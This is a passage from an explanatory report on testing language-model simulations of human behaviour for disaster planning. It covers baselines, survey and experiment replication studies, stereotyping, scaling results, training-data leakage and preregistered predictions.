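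The middle forecast is the most useful, but it has the lowest correlation. The amplitude score doesn't distinguish it from the bottom forecast, in which people go out more during the crisis, because the formula ignores whether a change is an increase or a decrease. Simulations can get this direction wrong in practice. Xia and colleagues' agents without data on real routines spent more time on needs such as sleeping and eating in the heat, while real Philadelphians spent less.

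### The two parts of a crisis test

A no-change forecast costs almost nothing, so a simulation that cannot beat it adds nothing. One way to express the comparison is a skill score:

skill = 1 − MSE(simulation) / MSE(no change)

A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that only matches the baseline scores 0. In the example, the forecast with more people at home scores 0.78 and the one with fewer scores −3. The "no change" baseline depends on the question. For daily routines, it is behavior on an ordinary day. For a hurricane, it could be the share of people who left in the last comparable storm. For a repeated survey, it is the previous result, which was more accurate than the model in Imam's European test.

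A simulation can beat this baseline by accident. Suppose simulated people stay home too much on normal days, with shares of 0.9, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and do not react to the crisis at all. Their crisis day then matches the real one perfectly, with an error of zero, although they have responded to nothing. So a crisis test needs two parts. The simulation has to beat a no-change forecast, and its own change from normal to crisis has to match the human change in direction and size, slot by slot:

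change error = (1/k) Σ[(sᵢ − s⁰ᵢ) − (cᵢ − nᵢ)]²

where s is the simulated crisis day and s⁰ the simulated normal day. The people who never react score 0.0225 on this measure, exactly as badly as the copied forecast.

The change should be scored separately because simulations that match behavior well don't usually get changes right too, as Li and Ji (2026) found in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries did either one of 11 short exercises about climate change, such as writing a letter to a future generation, or no exercise. Three small language models then predicted each person's beliefs, support for climate policies and effort on a tree-planting task.

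The models' errors in predicting people's answers and actions were only 1.07 times those of ordinary regressions fitted to human data. Their errors were 2.10 times those of the regressions when predicting the effects of the exercises, meaning the difference between people who did an exercise and people who did not. Across countries, the rank correlation between the two kinds of error was 0.10, so the models' accuracy on answers and actions in a country was a poor guide to their accuracy on effects there.

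Li and Ji chose prompts using only people who had not done the climate exercise, much as a disaster researcher might tune a simulation on normal days. The prompt that best predicted those people included examples from similar respondents, but in the full experiment it increased the error in predicted effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. The models were lightweight and are now old, and a climate exercise is much milder than a flood, so the exact ratios may not carry over. Change still needs to be scored separately, because a simulation can roughly match responses on both a normal day and a crisis day and still get the difference between them wrong.

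### Why a believable agent is no evidence about a population

Language models are good at giving plausible reasons for a simulated person's behavior, but a plausible reason doesn't show how many real people would behave that way. A simulated resident might stay because her husband is still at work, and some real people do stay for that reason. But a thousand agents can each give a sensible reason for staying in a town where most real people would leave.

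Researchers have often judged simulations by whether they seem believable. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 simulations in which language-model agents interact. Of these, 22 relied mainly on subjective judgments of realism, and 15 of those had no other validation. Sometimes a language model made the judgments. One person classified the papers, and the review covers only those found by March 2025, so the proportions may have changed since then.

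In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues define the "Fluency Fallacy" as people's failure to tell sound agent decisions from unsound ones when both come with fluent explanations. They also warn of "physics washing", in which a rigorous simulated environment makes untested behavior seem credible. For example, an evacuation simulator with accurate roads and flood depths can look convincing even if nobody has checked whether its residents decide to leave when real people would.

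Even a correct total does not show that the agents behave for the right reasons. Half of a town's residents might stay because they have no transport, or because they distrust the warning. The evacuation rate is the same in both cases, but extra buses would help only in the first. Modelers use the term equifinality when different causes produce the same result. It matters most in a novel crisis, because the conditions that made the total correct may no longer hold. In older simulations, researchers could read the rules that agents followed, but a language model's "rule" is spread across its weights and can't be read the same way.

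Taillandier and colleagues propose a test of whether the agents' conversations affect the town-level result. The researcher replaces the agents with simple ones that never interact and that choose each action with the same overall probabilities as the originals. If the result is the same, the conversations did not explain it. The test does not show whether real people would act that way.

### Questions to ask of a reported match

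Larooij and Törnberg ask whether a validation fits the model's purpose, uses human evidence and remains valid across repeated runs. For a crisis simulation, those standards and the problems above lead to more specific questions.

1. Does the match concern the quantity the planner will use? A correct evacuation total is no basis for allocating buses between neighborhoods.
2. Did the human data record actions or only intentions?
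3. Which simple forecast did the simulation beat, and by how much? "Better than another language model" is a weak result if copying the normal day would have done as well.
4. Did simulated behavior change in the right direction, by the right amount and in the right groups?
5. How closely would a second human sample have matched? If two random halves of a survey differ by three points, a simulation with a three-point error is already about as good as the data can show.
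6. Do trivial changes alter the result? When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, about 10% of two Claude models' predictions on American attitudes changed, compared with 1% to 3% when they simply ran the same prompt again.
7. How many outputs did the researchers discard? The smallest model in the same study gave unusable answers 85% of the time when asked for probabilities on the World Values Survey.
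8. Could the model have read about the event or its results in training?
9. Does the claim rest on resemblance alone, or on a statistical correction with human data? *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that better prompts and fine-tuning do not by themselves provide formal statistical guarantees.

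## How well simulated respondents do in ordinary surveys and experiments

Simulated respondents ought to do best on everyday opinion questions, because people have written extensively about politics, money and health, and pollsters have published the answers for decades. Accuracy on these questions is probably an upper limit on accuracy in a crisis. Language models rank the effects of different messages about as well as human forecasters do, but they are much worse at estimating the size of those effects or the share of a particular group that holds an opinion.

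### Ranking messages by their effects

The best evidence for simulated respondents comes from *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Nature*, July 2026), which collected 70 US survey experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. In a typical survey experiment, researchers randomly divide people into groups, show one group a message, ask everyone the same questions and calculate the difference between the groups' average answers.

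The team gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical Americans along with the messages and questions, then did the same subtraction on the simulated answers. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85, and 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data. The final paper also found high correlations for studies that became public only after GPT-4's training cutoff, so leakage does not explain the result.

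GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, and a combination of the two was more accurate than either alone, according to Steve Bickley, an economics researcher at Queensland University of Technology who was not part of the team. Combining forecasts helps when their errors differ, because some of the errors cancel. An emergency office with experienced staff would therefore gain more from averaging a model's forecasts with the staff's than from replacing the staff's forecasts with the model's.

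The predicted effects were also about twice as large as the real ones, which a correlation cannot show. Suppose three drafts of an evacuation message raise the share of residents who leave by 2, 4 and 6 percentage points, and a model predicts 4, 8 and 12. The correlation is 1, and a planner using the model would correctly pick the third draft. But in a town of 50,000, the planner would overestimate the number of people on the roads by 3,000.

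Halving every prediction would correct the overestimates in this example. Ashokkumar and colleagues could calculate how much GPT-4 overestimated effects because they had hundreds of real effects to compare with its predictions. Disaster researchers have few real effects from which to calculate a correction, and they can't be sure that the correction from ordinary surveys would apply to disasters.

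Accuracy also falls on harder material. The team assembled a second archive of 15 megastudies, large experiments that compare many treatments at once, with 606 effects. Correlations were lower for these studies, though still comparable to those of experts' pooled forecasts. *The AI interviewer* summarizes a study in which Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects, meaning the average difference a treatment makes, but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one thing depends on another. Much of what a planner needs to know involves interactions. For example, an evacuation order might get car owners to leave but have no effect on people without cars.

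### Estimating what people think

Polls are harder to simulate than experiments in one respect. An experiment compares two groups, so an error that affects both equally cancels out. If a model overstates support for a policy by 10 points both with and without a message, its estimate of the message's effect is unaffected, but its estimate of support in a poll is 10 points too high.

In September 2026, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, gave AI models profiles of people and compared the resulting digital twins with high-quality opinion polls (*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, 2026). They included questions on current events and factual knowledge, and repeated the test with different models. The twins estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The team also reports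 in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) that the twins exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal.

Morris, Leff and Enns tested a digital-twin system called THESEUS in Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*. It came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people preferred for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it missed by as much as 12.8 points. Pollsters ask about presidential approval and party preference constantly, so a model has had many chances to learn the answers. In the first hours of a disaster, nearly every question a planner has will be new.

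Adding more twins made almost no difference. When the researchers went from 500 to 5,000, the error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. In a random sample of people, chance error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. For an opinion that half the population holds, it is typically

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 2.2 points with 500 people, and √(0.5 × 0.5 / 5,000) ≈ 0.7 points with 5,000.

That rule applies only to error from the chance selection of respondents. If every twin comes from a model that misrepresents what people think, using 5,000 of them makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the model's error.

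Elections test simulated respondents against actual behavior. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 races. The synthetic polls had a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points on the margin between the two parties, compared with 6.4 points for averages of ordinary polls from the same day. The gap is modest, but the synthetic polls were less accurate than averages anyone can look up.

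Like Verasight, Pew is not a neutral judge, because it regards interviewing real people as essential to measuring opinion. Academic results on twins are mixed. In Park and colleagues' interview study, twins built from two-hour interview transcripts were nine percentage points more accurate than demographic personas. In the much broader set of tests in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins were about 75% accurate but no better than demographic personas. The correlation between a twin's answers and the real person's was only about 0.2.

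These last two figures are compatible, because a twin that always gives the most common answer can be right most of the time without showing who would answer differently. Park and colleagues may have done better because their interviews were rich, or because their questions were easier to answer from a life story.

### Too little disagreement

In *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT personas based on real participants in the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies and had it rate social groups on a "feeling thermometer", a scale from cold to warm. The average ratings were close to the human ones, but individual ratings varied too little from one persona to the next.

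Later models often show the same fault. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) summarizes a Verasight test in which the language models missed two standard political measures by 4 to 23 points. Even the best model almost never answered "don't know", which about 3% of people chose. A group that small is easy to ignore in an opinion poll, but in an evacuation the undecided may be a large group, and the one that a better warning could most easily persuade.

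Part of the problem is that tuned models tend to repeat a single answer. Jang and colleagues also found this on real Pew questions. They gave GPT-4o personas with six traits (race, sex, age, education, income and party) and asked the same persona the same question 50 times. In 57% of the combinations of persona and question, all 50 answers were identical.

A persona with six traits stands for many thousands of people who disagree with each other. Although one real person might give the same answer 50 times, a fixed answer from the persona removes that disagreement. The cause does not seem specific to opinions. When told to pick a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o returned 42 in 78% of calls. With 42 ruled out, it returned 37 about half the time. Having the model work through a sampling procedure step by step did not help, because the procedure itself depends on a random number.

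GPT-4o did better when Jang and colleagues skipped the personas and asked it to describe how the whole population would answer. They scored both methods by total variation distance, which for shares p and q of each answer j is

TV = ½ Σ |pⱼ − qⱼ|

and equals the fraction of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. Sampling personas one at a time gave a distance of 0.46 from the human results. The description gave 0.22. That is a large improvement, but more than a fifth of the answers would still have to change.

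A description also contains no individuals, and a simulated evacuation needs residents who leave from particular houses. Jang and colleagues instead shuffled the answer options and reworded the question between calls, which cut the error by 21%. This variety comes from the model's sensitivity to wording, so there is little reason to expect it to match the reasons real neighbors differ. A simpler fix is to have the model estimate the chance that each kind of resident leaves, then have an ordinary program draw each resident's decision at random. The residents' decisions would then differ again, but the split would be only as accurate as the model's estimates.

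### Groups as stereotypes

Uniform answers within groups can also exaggerate the differences between them. Suppose 60% of older residents and 40% of younger ones would stay home during a flood warning. If a model gives every persona its group's most common answer, all the older residents stay and all the younger ones leave, so the gap grows from 20 points to 100.

According to a May 2026 explanation from the Pew Research Center, studies commonly find that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones and understate how much people disagree. An evacuation planner who relied on these estimates might aim every message about staying too long at older residents and neglect younger ones, even if 40% of them also mean to stay.

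Simulations can also err in the opposite direction. In the twins that Morris and colleagues tested, results by party were off by 10 to 14 points because the simulation moved groups toward an even split. In the *Nature* archive, GPT-4's predictions were somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples, as Bickley notes, although Pew found especially large errors for Republicans. Ashokkumar and colleagues used the archive to score predictions of messages' effects, whereas Pew scored predictions of opinions. A model can apparently predict a group well on one measure and poorly on the other, so no single adjustment, such as shrinking every difference between groups, would correct both kinds of simulation.

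### Answer profiles that fit nobody

Simulated people may also combine answers in ways real people do not. Kumagae and Kaneko measure this fault with a score they call the respondent coverage gap, where 1 is the target and higher is worse. On 100 questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies, their six language models scored between 1.28 and 1.37. A program that drew each answer independently scored 1.25, and a statistical model that also captured links between questions scored 1.09.

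Kumagae and Kaneko then measured the distance in the other direction, from each simulated respondent to the nearest real one. This showed that two models with almost the same coverage gap had opposite faults.

| Model | Coverage gap | Distance from simulated to real people | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.35 | 0.84 | Simulated people cluster around typical profiles |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.35 | 1.21 | Some simulated people resemble no real respondent |

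The clustering may be the more dangerous fault in a disaster simulation because it is hard to notice. Every simulated resident looks reasonable, but the simulation leaves out unusual people, who may need the most help, such as a man who distrusts the county, cares for a bedridden parent and has no car.

The models captured some real links between answers. When the researchers adjusted the simulated answers to match human percentages on each question, all six models scored better than the program that drew answers independently, but none scored as well as the statistical model. The adjustment requires human answers to the same questions, and a planner who had those for a new crisis would have much less reason to simulate it.

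### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Errors cancel in a comparison only if they are the same on both sides. They did not cancel in the 62-country climate experiment analyzed by Li and Ji. The three models predicted individual answers and actions almost as accurately as the regressions did. But on scales from 0 to 100, their estimates of the exercises' effects were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions.

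Behavior was the hardest part to simulate. The simulated people acted on their beliefs far more consistently than the real ones did. The correlation between belief in climate change and the amount people did on the tree-planting task was only 0.11 in the human data, but 0.39 in the simulated data with the standard prompt. It reached 0.75 when the prompt told the model to reason from a theory that links values and beliefs to action. A flood simulation with this fault would predict that nearly everyone who fears the water leaves town, including people who in reality have no ride or are waiting for a relative.

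Li and Ji also edited the texts of three exercises by rewording them, removing their persuasive content or reversing their arguments. Predicted attitudes generally moved in the direction of the argument, but predicted actions showed no consistent pattern, so the predictions of behavior seem to have depended little on what the text argued. When a statement was added that behavior usually changes less than attitudes, the error fell for one exercise, stayed almost the same for the second and rose by 8 points for the third.

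The prompt also mattered a great deal. With the prompt that best matched people who had done no exercise, Claude 3 Haiku's error on the tree-planting effects rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. The theory-based prompt exaggerated the link between belief and action, but it had the lowest overall error on effects, at 5 to 6 points.

Two more experiments, covering 12 and 27 countries and 20,785 people, gave the same general result. These findings conflict with the *Nature* study less than they first appear to, because the two studies tested different things. Ashokkumar and colleagues mostly showed that GPT-4 puts effects in the right order in American surveys. Li and Ji measured the size of the errors across many countries and included a task that took effort.

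### Whether larger models will fix this

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, tested whether simulations improve as developers spend more computing power on training. They used 85 models that differed in size and computing budget but shared a design and a source of training text. Their measure was loss, which is low when a model gives high probability to the answer a person actually gave. The results roughly followed a straight line on logarithmic scales:

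log(L) ≈ β log(C) + α

where L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. Because β is negative, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by the same proportion. If β were −0.05, for example, ten times the computing power would multiply the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, and a hundred times would multiply it by 0.79.

Such a line explained 97% of the variation in loss for choices in psychology experiments, 85% for answers to the World Values Survey, and 88% for a task that predicted people's 2019 answers in a long-running US study from their earlier ones. The researchers then used 35 existing open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, to estimate how accuracy changes as loss falls. Accuracy on most opinion and behavior tasks should improve quickly with scale, especially for populations that appear often in English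 web text.

The exceptions are a problem for disaster planning. Accuracy improved slowly for changes in people's answers over the years and for the opinions of groups with little presence online. Larger models did not come closer to human risk aversion, the tendency to prefer a safe option to a gamble, and further training on human choices did not change this for models of up to 8 billion parameters. Laboratory gambles are very different from decisions in a flood, but both involve choice under risk, so a simulation that gets the gambles wrong needs direct evidence of its accuracy in floods before anyone trusts it there.

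Newer commercial models have not clearly improved simulated polling either. In a Verasight comparison with 1,500 US adults, GPT-4o-mini did better than the later o3 and GPT-5. Morris and Leff repeated the exercise with GPT-5.2 and 2,000 adults, using questions on topics from meal-delivery apps to fighting a velociraptor, and confirmed the firm's earlier findings.

Tuning could explain why this differs from the scaling results. Ziems and colleagues studied base models, while the polling tests used tuned ones. Jang and colleagues found that the answers of one open model, OLMo-2, moved further from a requested distribution at every stage of tuning, with the distance rising from 0.24 for the base model to 0.44 at the end. Larger models may learn more about how people differ, but tuning may then cause them to lose the ability to reproduce those differences when they generate answers one at a time.

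The models' ages also limit what these tests can settle:

| Test | Main models | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Bisbee and colleagues | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 2022 |
| Ashokkumar and colleagues | GPT-4 | 2023 |
| Jang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 2024 |
| Li and Ji | GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2024–2025 |
| Morris and Leff | GPT-5.2 | 2025 |
| Kumagae and Kaneko | GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and four open models | 2024–2026 |

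Several of these models are small, cheap versions, which researchers choose because a simulation needs thousands of calls. The strongest models of late 2026 might do considerably better, and the *Nature* result in particular may understate what is now possible. Kumagae and Kaneko also tried the larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but neither matched the statistical model.

### Can anyone correct the errors?

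Optimists can point out that GPT-4, a general-purpose model from 2023, matched pooled human forecasts on experiments it could not have read about, and that training models for the task helps. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments and improved their predictions for studies outside the training set. On the optimists' view, most of the present faults come from using a chatbot for a job its developers did not train it to do. Anthis told Miller in 2025 that another year of work could bring substantial improvements if enough researchers took part.

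The critics' best argument is more about trust than average accuracy. Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warn of "illusions of understanding", in which useful output leads people to overestimate how much they understand. Bickley applies this warning to the *Nature* result. A model can forecast correctly without anyone knowing why, in which case nobody can predict where its forecasts will stop working.

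Both sides could accept the figures above, but they disagree about whether the errors are regular enough to correct in a situation where nobody has human data yet. A constant twofold error would be easy to correct. Li and Ji's results suggest that the errors are much less regular than that, at least for older and smaller models. For GPT-4o-mini, only three of the ten countries with the most accurate answers were also among the ten with the most accurate effects. An emergency office could reasonably use a simulated sample to narrow ten draft warnings to three, then test those on residents. To decide how many buses to order, it would need evidence about the size of the response, which the models predicted least accurately.

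## Crises the model has never read about

Researchers usually test simulations on past disasters because they cannot wait for new ones. A current language model's training data probably includes accounts of those disasters and how people responded. Because of this leakage, a high score may come from memorized outcomes, which don't help predict how people will respond to a new disaster.

Leakage can be hard to spot because the model may use what it knows without mentioning it. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) gives the example of a model told to answer as if it were 2018 and asked when Tokyo will host the Olympics. The right answer is 2020, the year scheduled at the time. A model that answers 2021 has used its knowledge that COVID-19 delayed the Games. Similarly, a model that has read about a deadly fire in a town might have its simulated residents leave earlier than the real ones,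 who did not know what was coming.

He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, write the problem as an equation. In words, it is

measured error = error on truly unseen events − leakage

Suppose a simulation's predicted evacuation rate is off by 4 percentage points for a flood described in the model's training data, but would have been off by 10 points without that data. Leakage accounts for the 6-point difference, and a planner who relies on the 4-point figure for a new flood will badly underestimate the error.

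### Two earthquakes from the training years

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as World Models*, had models estimate how strongly people felt two California earthquakes, Napa in 2014 and Ridgecrest in 2019. For each earthquake, they chose 100 zip codes and about 50 points in each. The prompt for each point gave the earthquake's magnitude and depth, the distance from the epicenter, the soil, the nearby buildings, local census figures and a street photograph. The model answered with a level from I to XII on the Modified Mercalli scale. At level III, people indoors clearly notice the shaking, and at level XII, damage is total. The researchers compared averages of the model's answers with the public's reports of shaking, collected by the US Geological Survey's "Did You Feel It?" system.

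The paper's abstract gives a correlation of 0.88 and a typical error of 0.77 levels for zip codes. In the detailed results, both figures are for counties, and they come from different models and different earthquakes. GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.88 for Napa, but its typical error there was 2.37 levels. GPT-4.1-mini had a typical error of 0.77 levels for Ridgecrest, with a correlation of 0.76. The best correlation for zip codes was 0.77.

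Both earthquakes happened years before these models came out. The prompt gave a false date in June 2025 but kept the true magnitude, depth and coordinates, which are enough to identify each earthquake. To check for leakage, Li and colleagues removed the names of cities and states and reran two models on the Napa earthquake. The zip-code correlation barely changed for GPT-4.1-mini but fell from 0.58 to 0.38 for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

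They concluded that they could rule out leakage, which seems too strong. Haiku may have used remembered reports, or the place names may have given it legitimate information about local conditions, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations. GPT-4.1-mini's stable result doesn't rule out leakage either, because the other identifying details were still in the prompt.

The correlation might not be due to leakage, because shaking weakens with distance from the epicenter and the models' estimates clearly followed distance. A formula based on magnitude and distance would be the natural baseline, but the study compared language models only with one another. It also measured what people felt, such as dishes rattling, and not whether they ran outside or checked on a neighbor.

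### GPT-3 and COVID-19

One way to avoid leakage is to use a model whose training text predates the crisis. GPT-3's training text ended in October 2019, just before COVID-19 emerged. *In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024) used GPT-3 to simulate how American liberals and conservatives would answer questions about the pandemic.

The researchers began each prompt with a persona, either a strong conservative and lifelong Republican who was proud to have voted for Donald Trump, or a matching liberal Democrat who had voted for Hillary Clinton. They then wrote that COVID-19, caused by a new coronavirus, had become one of the biggest political issues, with "a lot of controversy" over a question such as whether masks should be mandatory. They ended with an unfinished sentence like "I believe this is a", which GPT-3 completed with phrases such as "terrible idea" or "great plan". They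 covered 49 issues in 179 wordings and collected 500 completions of each wording for each persona, or 179,000 in total.

A second model converted every answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers then calculated

score = cos(answer, "good idea") − cos(answer, "bad idea")

where cos is cosine similarity, which is higher for phrases with closer meanings. Some issues used other pairs, such as "mandatory" and "optional". For each wording, they compared the average scores of the liberal and conservative personas. They counted a prediction as correct if the gap ran in the same direction as in real surveys of the pandemic period. GPT-3 was right in 84% of cases, and guessing would be right in about half.

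The simulated liberals were more willing than the simulated conservatives to be vaccinated and wear masks, and more supportive of mandates and business closures. But the simulation got the partisan difference backwards on other questions, with conservatives more supportive of requiring proof of vaccination to board a plane or enter a bar, and more likely to call the virus dangerous. The answers on schools were contradictory, since the liberal personas were more favorable than the conservative ones both to keeping schools open and to closing them.

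Kozlowski and colleagues also prompted GPT-3 to explain its answers by adding "This is because" after them. Liberal personas more often cited safety and trust in science and government, while conservative personas more often cited freedom and distrust of officials. These associations may also explain the error about fear, since some simulated liberals were calm because they trusted the government to handle the virus, and some simulated conservatives feared the virus as a foreign weapon.

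One reason a simulated resident gave for fearing the virus was that it had killed about 60% of the people infected. GPT-3 had no information about how deadly COVID-19 was, and the prompt supplied none. A simulated resident who believes this figure is reacting to a much deadlier disease than COVID-19. Anyone who simulates a new hazard therefore has to describe it in the prompt, at a time when officials may know little about it.

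### How much the 84% shows

The score measures only whether a simulation predicts the direction of the gap. If 60% of liberals and 40% of conservatives support a rule, a simulation that predicts 95% and 5% gets full credit, and so does one that predicts 51% and 49%. Neither would help a health department estimate how many people will comply. The answers were also opinions, and predicting protective behavior in an epidemic is a separate and harder test.

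The 49 issues are also less independent than they look. Most are versions of the same question, whether liberals or conservatives want more caution, so a model that answers it correctly will get most of the issues right. The rule "liberals favor the cautious option" would probably have beaten GPT-3. But nobody could have been sure of that rule in 2019. Kozlowski and colleagues point out that political psychologists had linked conservatism with fear of threats and contamination, and that Republicans worried more than Democrats about Ebola in 2014. GPT-3's success on this uncertain question is therefore closer to one correct prediction than to forty.

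The prompt also gave GPT-3 some help by describing the issues as political and controversial, which is part of what a forecaster would have wanted to know, and by listing the right issues. A planner in late 2019 would have had to think of mask mandates and vaccine rules for schools without having seen the debates over them.

The choice of personas exaggerated the division further, because many Americans are not strong partisans. When the researchers left out the line about Trump or Clinton, the gaps generally shrank but rarely disappeared.

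Timing may matter most to an emergency planner. The earliest real surveys about COVID-19 found relatively little division between the parties, but a sizable gap had appeared by March 2020. GPT-3's answers therefore resemble the later partisan split more than the public's first reaction. An official who ran the simulation in January would have prepared for a split that had not yet happened, without learning when to expect it.

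Comparing COVID-19 with established topics gives a rough measure of how much novelty reduced accuracy. The researchers used the same method on 37 questions about established topics such as abortion and gun control, and most wordings gave the right direction on 35 of them, or 95%. The drop to 84% for COVID-19 is modest. GPT-3 could apply a familiar pattern to an unfamiliar subject, at least for long-running political divisions.

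### Removing later knowledge from a model

GPT-3 is far weaker than current models, and this test works with it only for events after its training. Researchers have tried three ways to recreate, in other models, its lack of data on those events.

The easiest way to imitate a model that has never read about a crisis is to tell an existing model to answer as if its knowledge ended on an earlier date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* tested this on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and a large Llama model. A trial counted as a success if the instruction moved the model's answer toward the one that fitted the earlier date.

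| What the model had to ignore | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| A later fact | Who is US president, as of 2022 | 82.5% |
| A later meaning of a word | What "TikTok" means, as of about 2010 | 70.0% |
| The effects of a later event | When Tokyo will host the Olympics, as of 2018 | 19.2% |

The last row matters most for simulated people, because their behavior depends much more on the effects of events than on names and dates. Two reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, did better on these questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 51%. Newer models may do better still. But the researchers could recognize a failure only because each question had two options, one for each date. A simulated resident's decision to stay at home has no matching pair of dated options to show where it came from.

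The second way is unlearning, which suppresses chosen knowledge in a finished model. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, leave the large model as it is and correct its probabilities while it writes. They train two small models, one on text to forget and one on text to keep. For each possible next token x,

new(x) ∝ large(x) × [keep(x) / forget(x)]^α

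Each term is a model's probability for x, α sets the strength of the correction, and a final rescaling makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In the Olympics example, with invented numbers, the large model gives "2021" a probability of 80% and "2020" 20%. The forget model gives them 60% and 40%, and the keep model 20% and 80%. With α = 1, "2021" gets 0.8 × 0.2/0.6 ≈ 0.27 and "2020" gets 0.2 × 0.8/0.4 = 0.4. After rescaling, the probability of "2021" drops from 80% to 40%. With α = 2, it is 10%.

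Merchant and Levy tested this method on company takeovers that Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had memorized. With the method, the model named the memorized companies significantly less often and scored almost as well as before on a test of general knowledge. Running two helper models with 4 billion parameters each adds about 30% to the computation. The method can become unstable if the small models use a different answer format from the large one.

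The tests concerned finance, and a takeover is easy to remove from a model because it is a short fact that can be put on a list. A pandemic changed schools, offices, sports and trust in government. To remove it, a researcher would need examples of all those effects and could never be sure the collection was complete.

The third way is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date, so that it never learns about later events. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes such models for every year from 1999 to 2024. The main difficulty was finding enough reliably dated text. The team had 7 billion tokens from before 2000, which they trained on several times, and 65 billion from later years.

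Tuning the models for chat could also have leaked later information into them, because developers tune with recent example conversations. The researchers had GPT-4.1 screen the examples and kept about 425,000 that contained no sign of anything from after 1999. They then gave the models unfinished sentences about presidents and major events. No model correctly completed a sentence about anything after its cutoff. Where the right ending was COVID-19, earlier models wrote "Asian flu", "Spanish flu" or something similar. This is good evidence that the models lack the plain facts, but testing a handful of famous events cannot rule out subtler traces from misdated documents.

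Training only on text from before a cutoff date makes the models less capable. To measure this, He and colleagues compared their chat models with Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small ordinary model that had seen about 31 times as much text. An automatic judge preferred the 1999 model's answers 12.6% of the time and the 2024 model's 16.8%, where 50% would mean equal quality. Since the 2024 model is nearly as weak as the 1999 one, the shortage of text seems to do more harm than the missing years. The models have about 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's 175 billion, so they are not ready to replace GPT-3 in a study like the COVID-19 one.

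Date-limited models can still provide a lower bound on what can be predicted without leakage, because any part of a crisis response they predict does not come from leakage. He and colleagues applied this reasoning to stock trades based on news headlines, where their date-limited models earned 54% to 62% of the risk-adjusted return of two ordinary models. The remainder could come from leakage, the ordinary models' greater ability, or both, and the comparison cannot separate the two.

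Kozlowski and colleagues want developers to train large models in date order and release a copy for each period. They name obstacles including the poorer quality of older text, web pages with unreliable dates, and the tendency of neural networks to lose earlier skills as they learn new ones. Until someone funds the work to overcome these, capable models may have been trained on text that describes a crisis's outcome, and researchers who want to rule that out have to use a weak model.

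### Predictions recorded before the answers exist

A prospective test avoids that choice. Researchers record the prediction before they collect the human data, so the result cannot be in even the newest model's training data.

In July 2026, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues used a language model to predict answers to a yearly survey of Baltimore City and the surrounding county (*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, 2026). They made a digital twin of each of 1,271 people who had taken part in 2025, using the person's profile and answers to 258 questions. For each twin, GPT-4.1 answered 22 questions that were not in the main 2025 set but would appear in 2026. The team preregistered these predictions, filing them in a dated record with the planned analysis, before 1,161 residents answered the real survey.

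The researchers wanted to help survey designers choose between questions, so they mainly scored rankings. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. To estimate the highest score they could reasonably expect, they also split the real residents into random halves and compared the two.

| Ranking of the questions by | Twins and residents | Two halves of the residents |
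|---|---|---|
| Difference between city and county | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Spread of answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

Four of the six results met the standard the team had set in advance, although the employment result did so only after they corrected a coding error. Two baselines based on the 2025 answers ranked the average answers much less well, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.19. These baselines were crude, and one predicted how often people walk from how often they attend religious services. Ten of the 22 questions had also appeared in 2024, but leaving them out raised the model's correlation for average answers to 0.80, so memory of old results does not explain that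 correlation.

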